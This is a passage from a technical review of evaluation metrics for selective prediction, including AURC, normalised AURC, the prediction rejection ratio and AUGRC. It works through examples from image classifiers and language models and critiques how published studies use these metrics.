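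The correction reverses the ranking of the two language models that Li and colleagues compared on school maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B had a better AURC than LLaDA-8B, but it was also right far more often. Putting their AURCs and accuracies into the formula gives a NAURC of about 0.68 for Qwen and 0.33 for LLaDA. LLaDA therefore does better on the normalised metric, as it did on AUROC.

Galil and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models of different accuracy. Cattelan and Silva object that someone who tunes a confidence score will naturally tune it on the metric used for evaluation. A change that improves AUROC can make AURC worse, so tuning on AUROC may optimise the wrong thing for a system that withholds answers. NAURC avoids this problem because, for a given model, it rises and falls with AURC.

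Cattelan and Silva describe NAURC as insensitive to accuracy. This is exactly true for perfect and random rankings, but only approximately true in between. Score B, for example, gives its higher value to 81% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If those rates stay fixed, its AUROC is 0.857 at any accuracy, but its NAURC is 0.22 when the model is right 90% of the time, 0.23 at 70% and 0.27 at 40%. AURC varies much more over the same range, from 0.026 to 0.334, but the differences in NAURC could still decide a close comparison between a strong and a weak model.

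### Repairing the classifier's confidence score

EfficientNet-V2-XL had a NAURC of 0.440, against 0.169 for ViT-B/32-SAM. Cattelan and Silva then showed that the fault lay in the confidence score and that the network needed no retraining. They took the classifier's logits z, subtracted their mean, divided by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as the confidence:

$$s=\max_k\frac{z_k-\bar z}{\lVert z-\bar z\rVert_p},\qquad \lVert v\rVert_p=\Bigl(\sum_k|v_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

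The only constant to fit is p. They chose it on 5,000 labelled images to minimize AURC and tested the result on the other 45,000, repeating everything for ten random splits. They compared this score with several simpler ones, and included VGG16, an older and less accurate classifier, as a contrast. The table gives the NAURC for each:

| Confidence score | Fitted to minimize | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
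|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen class | nothing | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| The same after temperature scaling | log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| The same after temperature scaling | AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | nothing | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest normalised logit | AURC | 0.169 | 0.202 |

With the last score, EfficientNet-V2-XL's AURC fell from 0.070 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.874. The model could reach a 2% error rate at 55% coverage, whereas previously it could not reach that error rate at any coverage. Using the gap between the two largest logits as the score gave most of the improvement without any labelled data.

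VGG16 gained nothing, because its original score was already the best of the five. Of the 84 classifiers, 26 did not improve noticeably, so Cattelan and Silva recommend comparing each new score with the original and keeping the original if it is better. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p nearly as well as possible.

The classifiers that improved tended to be underconfident, although Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the cause. A classifier can be underconfident because it leaves too much probability on its least plausible classes. Raising the logits to a high power makes the small ones negligible, which removes that distortion. Cattelan and Silva suspect training methods that use softened labels, such as label smoothing, but had not confirmed this.

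### When accuracy determines everything

After the repair, ranking the 84 classifiers by AURC gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Cattelan and Silva conclude that faulty scores had caused the apparent trade-off between accuracy and good confidence.

Part of this result is arithmetic. Rearranging the definition of NAURC gives

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\mathrm{AURC}^{*}+\mathrm{NAURC}\times(r-\mathrm{AURC}^{*})$$

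Every term on the right side of the formula except NAURC depends only on accuracy. Once the repair had brought nearly all the classifiers to a NAURC between about 0.15 and 0.23, accuracy was bound to account for most of the variation in AURC, since it still ranged from 57% to 89%. At 80% accuracy, a difference of 0.03 in NAURC changes AURC by 0.005, about as much as a change of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. The narrow range of NAURC is an empirical finding and does not follow from the formula.

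The more accurate classifiers still had somewhat better NAURCs. Cattelan and Silva take this to mean that better models also predict their own failures better. That may be true, but the calculation with score B's proportions shows that a small part of the pattern would appear even if every model had the same AUROC. NAURC also got worse for all the models on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, and the decline was about what one would expect from their lower accuracy.

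### Calibration and ranking across classifiers

The best method for calibration was not the best for ranking. Cattelan and Silva report these averages:

| Change to the confidence score | ECE | Average gain in NAURC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to log loss | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to AURC | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| Normalised logits and temperature, fitted to AURC | 0.108 | 0.068 |

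Fitting the temperature to log loss removed more than three quarters of the calibration error but achieved only about half of the possible gain in ranking. That half is a generous estimate because the average counts any loss, and any gain below 0.01, as zero. Fitting it to AURC instead left most of the calibration error in place.

This conflict comes mostly from using one temperature for two purposes. Recalibrating the best-ranking score afterwards, for example with Platt scaling, would leave its NAURC unchanged.

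Galil and colleagues had already found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of their classifiers, which is possible because a temperature on 1,000 logits can change the order of confidence across images. AUROC improved mainly when the fitted temperature was below 1, which raises confidence, and tended to get worse when it was above 1. These results fit the explanation that low confidence was the problem. Temperature scaling occasionally increased ECE, because the fitting procedure minimizes log loss rather than ECE.

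The relation between calibration and ranking also depended on the type of classifier. Across all 523 models, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was −0.44. Low ECE and high AUROC are both good, so a negative correlation means that models that do well on one metric tend to do well on the other. The correlation was −0.74 for 33 ResNet models but +0.76 for 28 XCiT models. Among the XCiT models, those that ranked better were usually worse calibrated, and higher accuracy went with better calibration but worse ranking.

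### The prediction rejection ratio

Many language model studies report a normalised metric with another name, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It compares the area under a curve of average quality against the share of outputs rejected with the areas for a random and a perfect order of rejection:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

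Here 1 is perfect, 0 is random and a negative value is worse than random. If quality means being right or wrong, the area is 1 − AURC, and substituting it gives

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{(1-\mathrm{AURC})-(1-r)}{(1-\mathrm{AURC}^{*})-(1-r)}=\frac{r-\mathrm{AURC}}{r-\mathrm{AURC}^{*}}=1-\mathrm{NAURC}$$

So PRR and NAURC are the same metric with opposite directions if the curve covers every rejection rate. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) uses this full range to evaluate software that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning. These graphs can be partly correct, so their quality is graded. The identity still holds if loss is 1 minus quality, but the area for a perfect ranking has to be computed from the data because the logarithmic formula applies only to right-or-wrong answers.

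*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) and *ReDAct* (2026) instead measure only up to 50% rejection, on the grounds that rejecting more would inflate quality artificially. This cut-off makes sense for a system that will never withhold more than half its answers, but it removes the low-coverage part of the curve, where EfficientNet-V2-XL did worst.

The original definition differs again. Malinin and Gales give it in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), a paper on translation and speech transcription. When the system rejects an output, a person supplies the correct one, so the curve shows the errors that remain among all inputs. Later studies cite this paper but average over only the retained outputs.

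The difference matters because the original version reduces to AUROC for right-or-wrong answers. At a given coverage, the errors that remain are the wrong answers above the threshold. Each wrong answer therefore adds to the area in proportion to the number of answers ranked below it. On average, wrong answers ranked below it make up r/2 of all answers, and right answers ranked below it make up (1 − r)(1 − AUROC). The area under the error curve (known on its own as AUGRC) is therefore

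$$G=r\left[\frac r2+(1-r)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\right]$$

It equals r/2 for a random order and r²/2 for a perfect one, so

$$\mathrm{PRR}_{\text{original}}=\frac{r/2-G}{r/2-r^2/2}=2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1$$

Galil and colleagues point out that 2·AUROC − 1 is also Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which psychologists have long used to measure how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. (The two are equal if no scores are tied.)

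For the 100-answer example, the three versions of PRR give:

| Version | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Retained answers, all rejection rates (1 − NAURC) | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Retained answers, up to 50% rejection | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Original, rejected answers corrected (2·AUROC − 1) | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Score B does better on all three here, but PRRs from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers used the same version.

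### What language model studies report

Recent studies differ, and several still use areas that vary with accuracy. Luo and colleagues summarise selective prediction with plain AURC. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) makes it the primary metric for multiple-choice questions and reports how much a new confidence score lowers it compared with the model's own probabilities. If both scores are for the same answers, accuracy cannot affect which one has the lower AURC on a given dataset. But it does affect the size of the reduction, so a reduction of 0.02 means much more at 95% accuracy than at 60%.

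*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports both, along with accuracy, ECE and AUGRC. The second paper compares models trained in different ways, so a model can increase its area under the accuracy-rejection curve just by answering more questions correctly. Reporting accuracy too at least lets readers see when that may have happened.

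*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses E-AURC and describes it as a measure between 0 and 1. That is correct, but E-AURC can't reach the upper part of that range. The worst possible ranking, with every wrong answer above every right one, scores at most ln 2, or about 0.69, and a random ranking scores at most 0.37. At 90% accuracy, an E-AURC of 0.09 is hardly better than random, though it may look close to perfect.

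Normalised metrics are also common. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) chose PRR as its main metric because normalisation makes it robust to an uneven mix of right and wrong answers. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses PRR in its text experiments. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which studies models that issue commands to other software, reports both NAURC and PRR because AURC depends on the base error rate.

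In that last study, the result was clearer on some metrics than on others. The researchers compared a score based on the output's token probabilities with a modified version on ten combinations of tasks. The modified score had the better PRR on all ten and the better NAURC on seven, with two ties and one loss of 0.01. AUROC differences were small and went in both directions. The study computed PRR at two rejection rates. Over the full range, PRR would have agreed with NAURC apart from rounding and the handling of ties, so the counts probably differ because of a cut-off. The ten combinations share the same four sets of tasks, so the function-calling study is right not to treat ten wins out of ten as a significance test.

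### What normalised scores hide

Removing accuracy from a metric has an obvious cost, since people who use a system care how often it is right. With its repaired score, EfficientNet-V2-XL happens to have the same NAURC as ViT-B/32-SAM:

| | EfficientNet-V2-XL, repaired | ViT-B/32-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| NAURC | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Base accuracy | 85.6% | 73.7% |
| AURC | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| Coverage at a 2% error rate | 55% | 36% |

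The repaired EfficientNet-V2-XL is the better choice of the two because it answers more questions at the same error rate, but NAURC rates them equally. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) states that PRR measures the quality of uncertainty independently of classification performance, which is both the metric's purpose and its limitation.

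A normalised score can improve when a model gets worse. Galil and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Ding and colleagues made a classifier's least confident correct predictions wrong without changing their confidence, and AUROC rose. The same happens with score A if the 22 correct answers at 0.55 become wrong. Accuracy drops from 70% to 48% and AURC worsens from 0.223 to 0.275, but AUROC improves from 0.643 to 0.885 and NAURC from 0.69 to 0.30.

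Galil and colleagues reply that the experiment is artificial, because a real model's confidence would change along with its prediction. They also argue that damaging the model really does make its confidence better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, and that real classifiers don't show the problem. Across their 523 models, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the best AUROC was the fourth most accurate.

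The argument about the damaged model is correct but doesn't help the user. At a threshold of 0.80, the original and damaged versions of score A give the same 60 answers with the same 12 errors, and at lower thresholds the original is better. The damaged version is not preferable at any threshold, so its better NAURC is no reason to choose it. The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation within single designs ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

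A better defence of NAURC is that a study can report accuracy next to it. Readers can then calculate AURC exactly from the two numbers, using the rearranged formula above. They can also tell whether a better AURC came from fewer mistakes or from better detection of mistakes, which they can't tell from AURC alone. A developer improving a confidence score needs to know this, but someone choosing a finished system can use AURC or, better still, the error rate at the coverage they plan to use.

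Reporting accuracy does not help if some mistakes are more serious than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC and E-AURC, even though one makes its serious mistakes with high confidence and the other with low confidence. The proof extends to any metric that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including NAURC and AUROC. A PRR based on graded quality could distinguish the two systems, but only if the grades reflected how serious each mistake was.

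## How much a confident error should count

Normalising AURC removes most of the effect of base accuracy but keeps the metric's emphasis on confident errors. A mistake on one of the most confident answers can raise AURC, E-AURC or NAURC more than dozens of mistakes near the bottom of the ranking. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this a flaw and propose a replacement, AUGRC, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Their main example compares two confidence scores for image classifiers. One has higher accuracy and a better ranking, but the other has the better AURC.

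### Four errors on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. The first score, DG-Res, comes from a classifier that learns how much to hold back on each image, like a gambler who keeps part of a stake in reserve. The second, MCD-PE, comes from running a classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off and averaging the predictions. Confidence is lower when the averaged prediction is spread more evenly over the classes.

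The classifier behind DG-Res misclassified 446 images. Four of these errors were among its most confident 27% of images, and each produced a peak in the risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues attribute DG-Res's worse AURC to these few errors. They also found that the images behind both scores' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

In the full benchmark, which averages five training runs on CIFAR-10, DG-Res ranks eighth of 13 scores on AURC but third on AUGRC. MCD-PE ranks fifth on AURC and seventh on AUGRC. Their AUGRC values (lower is better) are close, at 0.00440 for DG-Res and 0.00473 for MCD-PE.

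### What one error adds

Suppose that a wrong answer sits a fraction q from the top of the confidence order, so that q = 0.01 means the top 1%. The system gives this answer at every coverage c from q to 1. With N answers in total it gives cN of them, so the error adds 1/(cN) to selective risk. Its contribution to AURC is therefore

$$\frac1N\int_q^1\frac{dc}{c}=\frac{-\ln q}{N}$$

AUGRC replaces selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of wrong answers given by all N questions instead of by the cN answers given. The same error now adds 1/N at every coverage from q to 1:

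$$\frac1N\int_q^1dc=\frac{1-q}{N}$$

Without the common factor 1/N, the weights are:

| Position from the top (q) | Weight in AURC (−ln q) | Weight in AUGRC (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

An error's average weight across all positions in the confidence ranking is 1 in AURC and 0.5 in AUGRC, so AUGRC's weights have to be doubled for a fair comparison. After doubling, AURC still gives more weight to errors in roughly the most confident 20% of answers and less weight to all other errors.

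In a finite sample, an error in position k from the top adds

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=k}^{N}\frac1t\ \text{ to AURC},\qquad \frac{N-k+1}{N^2}\ \text{ to AUGRC}$$

Traub and colleagues print N − k − 1 in the second numerator, which would give the last answer a negative weight. With 10,000 images, an error on the most confident answer adds 0.00098 to AURC, almost as much as the 0.00101 that all 446 errors would add together under a perfect ranking. The same error adds 0.0001 to AUGRC, about a tenth of the 0.00099 that a perfect ranking would score.

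### AUGRC, accuracy and AUROC

The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, over every level of coverage. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and Traub and colleagues show that accuracy and AUROC determine it completely:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

This is the area derived earlier for the original prediction rejection ratio, with 1 − acc in place of r. AUGRC is also the probability that, of two randomly chosen answers, the second is wrong and passes a threshold set at the first one's confidence. Both answers are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and the second ranks higher in half of those cases. The first is right and the second wrong with probability acc(1 − acc), and the second then ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC.

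For the 100-answer example, where accuracy is 70%, this gives

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}_A=0.357\times0.21+0.045=0.120,\qquad \mathrm{AUGRC}_B=0.143\times0.21+0.045=0.075$$

So at a random level of coverage, the system gives a wrong answer to 12% of all questions when it uses score A and to 7.5% when it uses score B. Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that two random answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and ranks above the other, which is right. But that probability is twice AUGRC, or 0.24 for score A.

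Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives a formula that handles ties directly. If a tied group has s answers above it and ends at position e, each error in the group has a weight of

$$\frac{2N-s-e}{2N^2}$$

Score A's upper group has 12 errors with a weight of 0.007 each, and its lower group has 18 with a weight of 0.002 each, so the total is again 0.120. Kuboyama's formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines. Adding up the generalised risk at each step instead gives 0.1215, because each error then has slightly more weight. The choice of method can change the order of two models with different numbers of errors, so papers should state which one they use.

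When two confidence scores are applied to the same answers, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* reports AUGRC next to accuracy and AUROC, but readers could have calculated AUGRC from the other two for any single dataset.

### The five requirements

Traub and colleagues derive AUGRC from five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

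- Task alignment: the metric reflects both how often the classifier is wrong and how well the scores rank its errors.
- Monotonicity: improving one of these two factors while the other stays fixed improves the metric.
- Ranking interpretability: ranking quality depends on how many swaps separate the order from a perfect one, as in AUROC.
- Flexible scores: the metric works with any confidence score, not just probabilities.
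- Flexible errors: the metric can use graded errors as well as right-or-wrong ones.

By their account, AURC fails on monotonicity and ranking interpretability, AUROC ignores how often the classifier is wrong, and the Brier score works only for probabilities. Only AUGRC meets all five. They demonstrate the problem with AURC on three invented rankings of 20 predictions. A similar example with three new scores, C, D and E, looks like this:

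| Score | Positions of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| D | 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| E | 9, 10 and 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.079 |

E has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than C, but a much better AURC. Traub and colleagues found the same pattern with DG-Res and MCD-PE.

However, this counts as a failure only if AUROC is the right measure of ranking quality, which the third requirement assumes. AURC always improves when an error disappears or when a wrong answer moves below a right one. It disagrees with AUROC only when some errors move up and others move down, because the two metrics weight these moves differently. AUROC gives every move past a right answer the same weight, whereas AURC gives more weight to moves near the top of the order.

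If the system gives nine answers or fewer, it makes one error with score C and none with score D. If it gives between 11 and 19, it still makes only one error with C but makes two with D. D is therefore better for a user who accepts only a few answers, and C is better for one who accepts most of them. The two scores have the same AUGRC, but D has a clearly better AURC, which would lead the second user to choose the wrong score.

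### How often the choice changes the winner

Traub and colleagues compared the two metrics on 13 confidence scores and six image datasets. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, ranked the 13 scores on each sample and averaged the ranks. The two metrics gave different top threes on five of the six datasets. Significance tests indicated that the rankings were stable under each metric, so the differences are probably not due to which test images were chosen.

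The AURC and AUGRC rankings are also harder to compare because the researchers chose training settings separately for each metric for some methods. A method could therefore have one trained model in the AURC ranking and another in the AUGRC ranking. On the BREEDS dataset, one such method ranked seventh on AURC and second on AUGRC. With the same trained models for both metrics, it ranked first on AURC and second on AUGRC.

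A second set of rankings uses the original test sets instead of bootstrap samples, and the same models for both metrics. In these rankings, switching metrics brings a new method into the top three on only two of the six datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On SVHN, the new entrant has an AUGRC of 0.00340, and the next two methods have 0.00341. The choice of metric affects published rankings, but the count of five out of six overstates how often it changes which methods look best.

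### Accuracy as part of the result

AUGRC is designed to reflect accuracy, since a system can avoid giving wrong answers either by making fewer mistakes or by detecting more of them. A random ranking scores (1 − acc)/2 and a perfect one scores (1 − acc)²/2. A random ranking at 90% accuracy gets 0.050, a better (lower) score than the 0.080 of a perfect ranking at 60% accuracy. On AURC, the perfect ranking does slightly better, with 0.094 against 0.100, so accuracy influences AUGRC more than AURC in this comparison.

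Accuracy has the same influence on AUGRC for the two language models that Li and colleagues tested on school maths problems. From the published accuracy and AUROC, AUGRC comes to about 0.083 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.109 for LLaDA-8B. Qwen gets the better (lower) score because it makes fewer mistakes, although LLaDA's confidence is much better at ranking wrong answers below right ones. AUGRC therefore can't replace NAURC for a researcher who wants to know which model's confidence is better at detecting errors. Subtracting the perfect ranking's score and dividing by acc(1 − acc) would isolate the ranking, but the result is just 1 − AUROC.

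Including accuracy in a metric does prevent one odd result. When the 22 right answers in score A's lower group become wrong, AUROC and NAURC both improve, although the system is no better at any threshold. AUGRC correctly gets worse, rising from 0.120 to 0.164.

### Which levels of coverage matter

Traub and colleagues grant that selective risk is useful at a single threshold, such as for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. They object to averaging it over all thresholds because selective risk leaves out the cases that the system withholds. They argue that one should judge a whole system by the errors it lets through as a share of all the cases it receives.

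At any single coverage c, the two kinds of risk rank systems identically, because generalised risk is simply c times selective risk R(c). The areas differ only in how they average over coverage:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\int_0^1R(c)\,dc,\qquad 2\,\mathrm{AUGRC}=\int_0^1 2c\,R(c)\,dc$$

AURC is thus the expected error rate when every coverage is equally likely, and twice AUGRC is the expected error rate when the likelihood of each coverage is proportional to its size. Coverages below 10% get a tenth of the total weight in AURC but a hundredth in AUGRC.

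The best argument for AURC is that it gives confident errors more weight than AUGRC does. Suppose a system gets all of its most confident 1% of answers wrong. A user who accepts only those answers faces a 100% error rate, but the generalised risk at that coverage is just 1%. These errors add 0.056 to AURC and 0.010 to AUGRC, so a user who accepts only the most confident answers has good reason to prefer AURC's weights.

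Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, use E-AURC, which weights errors as AURC does, to judge how well Android malware detectors rank their own predictions. Confident errors are dangerous here because the system accepts them without review, and CADE, one of the detectors they tested, made most of its errors at high confidence. However, their simulated deployment withholds only 50 to 400 apps a month, because analysts can review only a small fraction of new apps. Such a system presumably works at high coverage, where AUGRC's weights would be more suitable.

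When the likely range of coverage is known, an average over that range alone is better than the full area under either curve. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for such cases. Coverage hardly changes within a narrow range, so the choice between the two kinds of risk makes little difference there. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* uses AURC as its main metric because AURC directly evaluates the trade-off between risk and coverage. AUGRC does too, so this isn't a reason to prefer AURC over AUGRC.

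### Weighting errors by stated confidence

A decision-maker rarely picks a coverage at random. More often, withholding an answer has a cost, and the system should answer when the expected cost of an error is lower. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS$_n$*, build a family of metrics on this idea. Let an accepted error cost 1 and a withheld answer cost γ. A user who trusts the stated confidence s accepts an answer when 1 − s is at most γ. The metric averages the resulting cost over all values of γ, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. For language models, the cost of one answer is

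$$n=0:\ (1-s)+w\,[-\ln(1-s)],\qquad n=1:\ (1-s)^2+2ws$$

where w is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With n = 1, all values of γ count equally, and the metric equals the Brier score plus the error rate. With n = 0, small values of γ count most, which means users for whom withholding an answer is cheap compared with giving a wrong one.

These penalties closely resemble the earlier weights. Replacing s with 1 − q, the share of answers ranked below the error, turns the n = 0 penalty for a wrong answer into −ln q, which is AURC's weight, and the n = 1 penalty into 2(1 − q), which is twice AUGRC's. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. By analogy, AURC's steep weights make sense in high-stakes uses, while AUGRC's suit a wider range of consequences.

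The analogy is limited because AURC uses rank instead of stated confidence. An error in the top 0.1% by confidence has a weight of 6.9 in AURC even if its stated confidence is only 60%. Estienne and colleagues consider it a major flaw that AURC and its variants don't measure whether confidence is calibrated. They acknowledge that their own metrics may be unsuitable if the user sets the threshold from data and doesn't need confidence to be a probability.

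The choice of n can reverse a comparison between confidence scores for language models. Estienne and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 455 TriviaQA questions with three kinds of confidence (lower is better in every column):

| Confidence score | Error rate | n = 0 | n = 1 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 6.4% | 0.213 | 0.121 | 0.015 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 6.4% | 0.449 | 0.117 | 0.031 |
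| Stated confidence | 5.9% | 0.503 | 0.113 | 0.016 |

Stated confidence ranks best at n = 1 and worst at n = 0, where confident errors are penalized much more heavily. The sample contains fewer than 30 errors for each score, and more than half of the lead at n = 1 comes from the lower error rate. The reversal therefore illustrates the effect of the weights well, but it is weak evidence about which score is better.

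The weights in AURC and AUGRC don't depend on how much harm an error does. *UtilityBench* proves that AURC can rank one system above another when an area based on the actual harm ranks them the other way round. This can happen when the first system's errors rank lower in confidence but do more harm. AUGRC has the same limitation when it counts every error as 1, but a researcher can replace the 1 with a measure of the error's harm.

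### Wrong labels

Weighting confident errors heavily is useful only if those errors are real. If the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer looks like a confident error. This problem is worse for better models, because they make fewer real errors and those tend to rank low in confidence.

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images have wrong labels, the classifier identified all ten correctly, and they are spread evenly through the confidence order. Counted as errors, they add about 0.001 to AURC, as much as 446 genuine errors would if ranked perfectly. They add 0.0005 to AUGRC, half the minimum AUGRC for 446 errors. If most of the ten are near the top, which is likely when the classifier is right, the effect on AURC is much larger, while the effect on AUGRC can at most double.

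The concern about label noise is well founded, though the CIFAR-10 comparison does not prove that wrong labels reversed the order. Some of the images were ambiguous, and high confidence on an ambiguous image is arguably a real fault. Correcting the labels and recalculating AURC would be a direct test.

Language model evaluations face the same risk when software marks the answers. Estienne and colleagues found that automatic marks on TriviaQA were often wrong and that this greatly affected the ranking of systems, on both standard metrics and their own, so they marked the 455 answers by hand. Checking only the most confident answers by hand takes less work and catches the marking mistakes that affect scores most. The check should include answers marked right, because correcting only those marked wrong would make every system look better than it is.

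### Estimating the area from a sample

A test set is a sample of the questions a system will face, so a measured AURC is an estimate. Zhou and colleagues studied how good an estimate it is. They define AURC for the whole population as an average of errors weighted, as above, by −ln q. In a sample, an answer's true q is unknown, because the share of answers with higher confidence might differ in a larger set of questions. They show that the usual formula replaces −ln q with its expected value given the answer's position in the sample.

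The estimated weights are least reliable for the most confident answers. In a sample of 1,000, the most confident answer has a weight of 7.5. By the formula that Zhou and colleagues derive, its root-mean-square error is about 1.3, which barely changes with sample size. An answer in the middle has a weight of 0.69 and an error of 0.03. The sample also tends to underestimate the very largest weights.

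These problems have less effect on the total, because each answer contributes only 1/N of its weight. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated AURC shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N / N), a rate slightly slower than the usual 1/√N. They tested this on image classifiers and on models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, splitting each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples. The batch estimates approached the value for the full set as the batches grew.

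Zhou and colleagues also tested SELE, a simpler formula that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* had proposed as an approximation to AURC that is easier to optimize. It did not converge to AURC, and they reject it as an estimator. SELE gives an answer in position k a weight of (N − k + 1)/N², the same weight it has in AUGRC when one adds up the risk at each step. SELE was therefore a poor estimate of AURC because it was measuring AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues later proposed as a separate metric.

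Twice SELE is not always an upper bound on AURC, although SELE's inventors claimed it was. Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample with five answers, of which only the most confident is wrong. AURC is then 0.457, while twice SELE is 0.4.

The choice of weights seems to matter less for training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10 with each set of weights. Both gave an AURC about 10% lower than the standard training loss did, and the two results differed by less than 0.1%. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares AURC's weights to those of inverse focal loss, a training objective that also emphasises examples the model is already confident about. Luo and colleagues write AURC with the same sample weights in their work on language models.

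Both areas also require more labels than accuracy does. If two systems give the same answer to a question, its label can't affect which system is more accurate, but it can affect AUGRC because the systems may rank that answer differently. Kuboyama's simplest example has two answers that the systems rank in opposite orders. If only one answer is wrong, the system that ranks it lower has the better AUGRC.

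Kuboyama calculated how many labels would settle such comparisons in 108 cases from nine datasets. Labels on the questions where the systems disagreed were always enough to show which was more accurate, but never which had the lower AUGRC. Settling the AUGRC comparison would have taken 56–57% of all labels on average, even for someone who knew in advance which ones to read. In ten further cases with pretrained image classifiers, finding the best confidence score took 68–91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC reduced this to 50–67%. That tolerance is larger than the 0.00033 difference between DG-Res and MCD-PE.

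## Comparing confidence across models of different accuracy

AURC and AUGRC both reward a model for making fewer mistakes, so neither can show on its own whether one model's confidence is more informative than another's. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tried to separate informativeness from accuracy with a measure from information theory, comparing four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one dataset, the most accurate model had the least informative confidence and the least accurate model had the most informative. On a second dataset, this relation disappeared. An earlier version of the study had reported a perfect inverse relation on the first dataset, but much of it came from faulty grading.

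### The share of uncertainty that confidence removes

Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, which makes 224,000 trials. The confidence score was the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens. The main comparison uses a temperature of 1, with one answer per question.

Before anyone looks at the confidence score, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right depends only on the base accuracy a. Its entropy, in bits, is

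$$H(a)=-a\log_2a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This is 1 at 50% accuracy and 0 for a model that is always right or always wrong. An informative score sorts the answers into groups with less uncertainty in each. Cacioli adapts a measure by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which divides the reduction by the original entropy:

$$\text{information share}=\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}=\frac{H(a)-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}H(\mathrm{acc}_k)}{H(a)}$$

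Score B splits the answers in the 100-answer example into 60 with 95% accuracy and 40 with 32.5% accuracy. The base accuracy is 70%, so the entropy is 0.881 bits before the split and 0.60 × 0.286 + 0.40 × 0.910 = 0.536 bits after it. Score B therefore removes (0.881 − 0.536)/0.881, or 39%, of the uncertainty, compared with 6% for Score A.

The measure closely resembles the ratio of the Brier score's resolution term to the outcome variance. That ratio is 0.45 for B and 0.07 for A. Like resolution, the measure does not depend on the order in which confidence ranks the groups. Cacioli checked that accuracy rose with confidence for all four models on both datasets, so this did not affect them.

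With real data, the study sorted the scores into eight groups at fixed quantiles. Even random scores look slightly informative in a finite sample, because the groups differ in accuracy by chance. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the scores 2,000 times and subtracted the average information in the shuffled scores from the original estimate.

### Results on two datasets

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information share, TriviaQA | Information share, Natural Questions |
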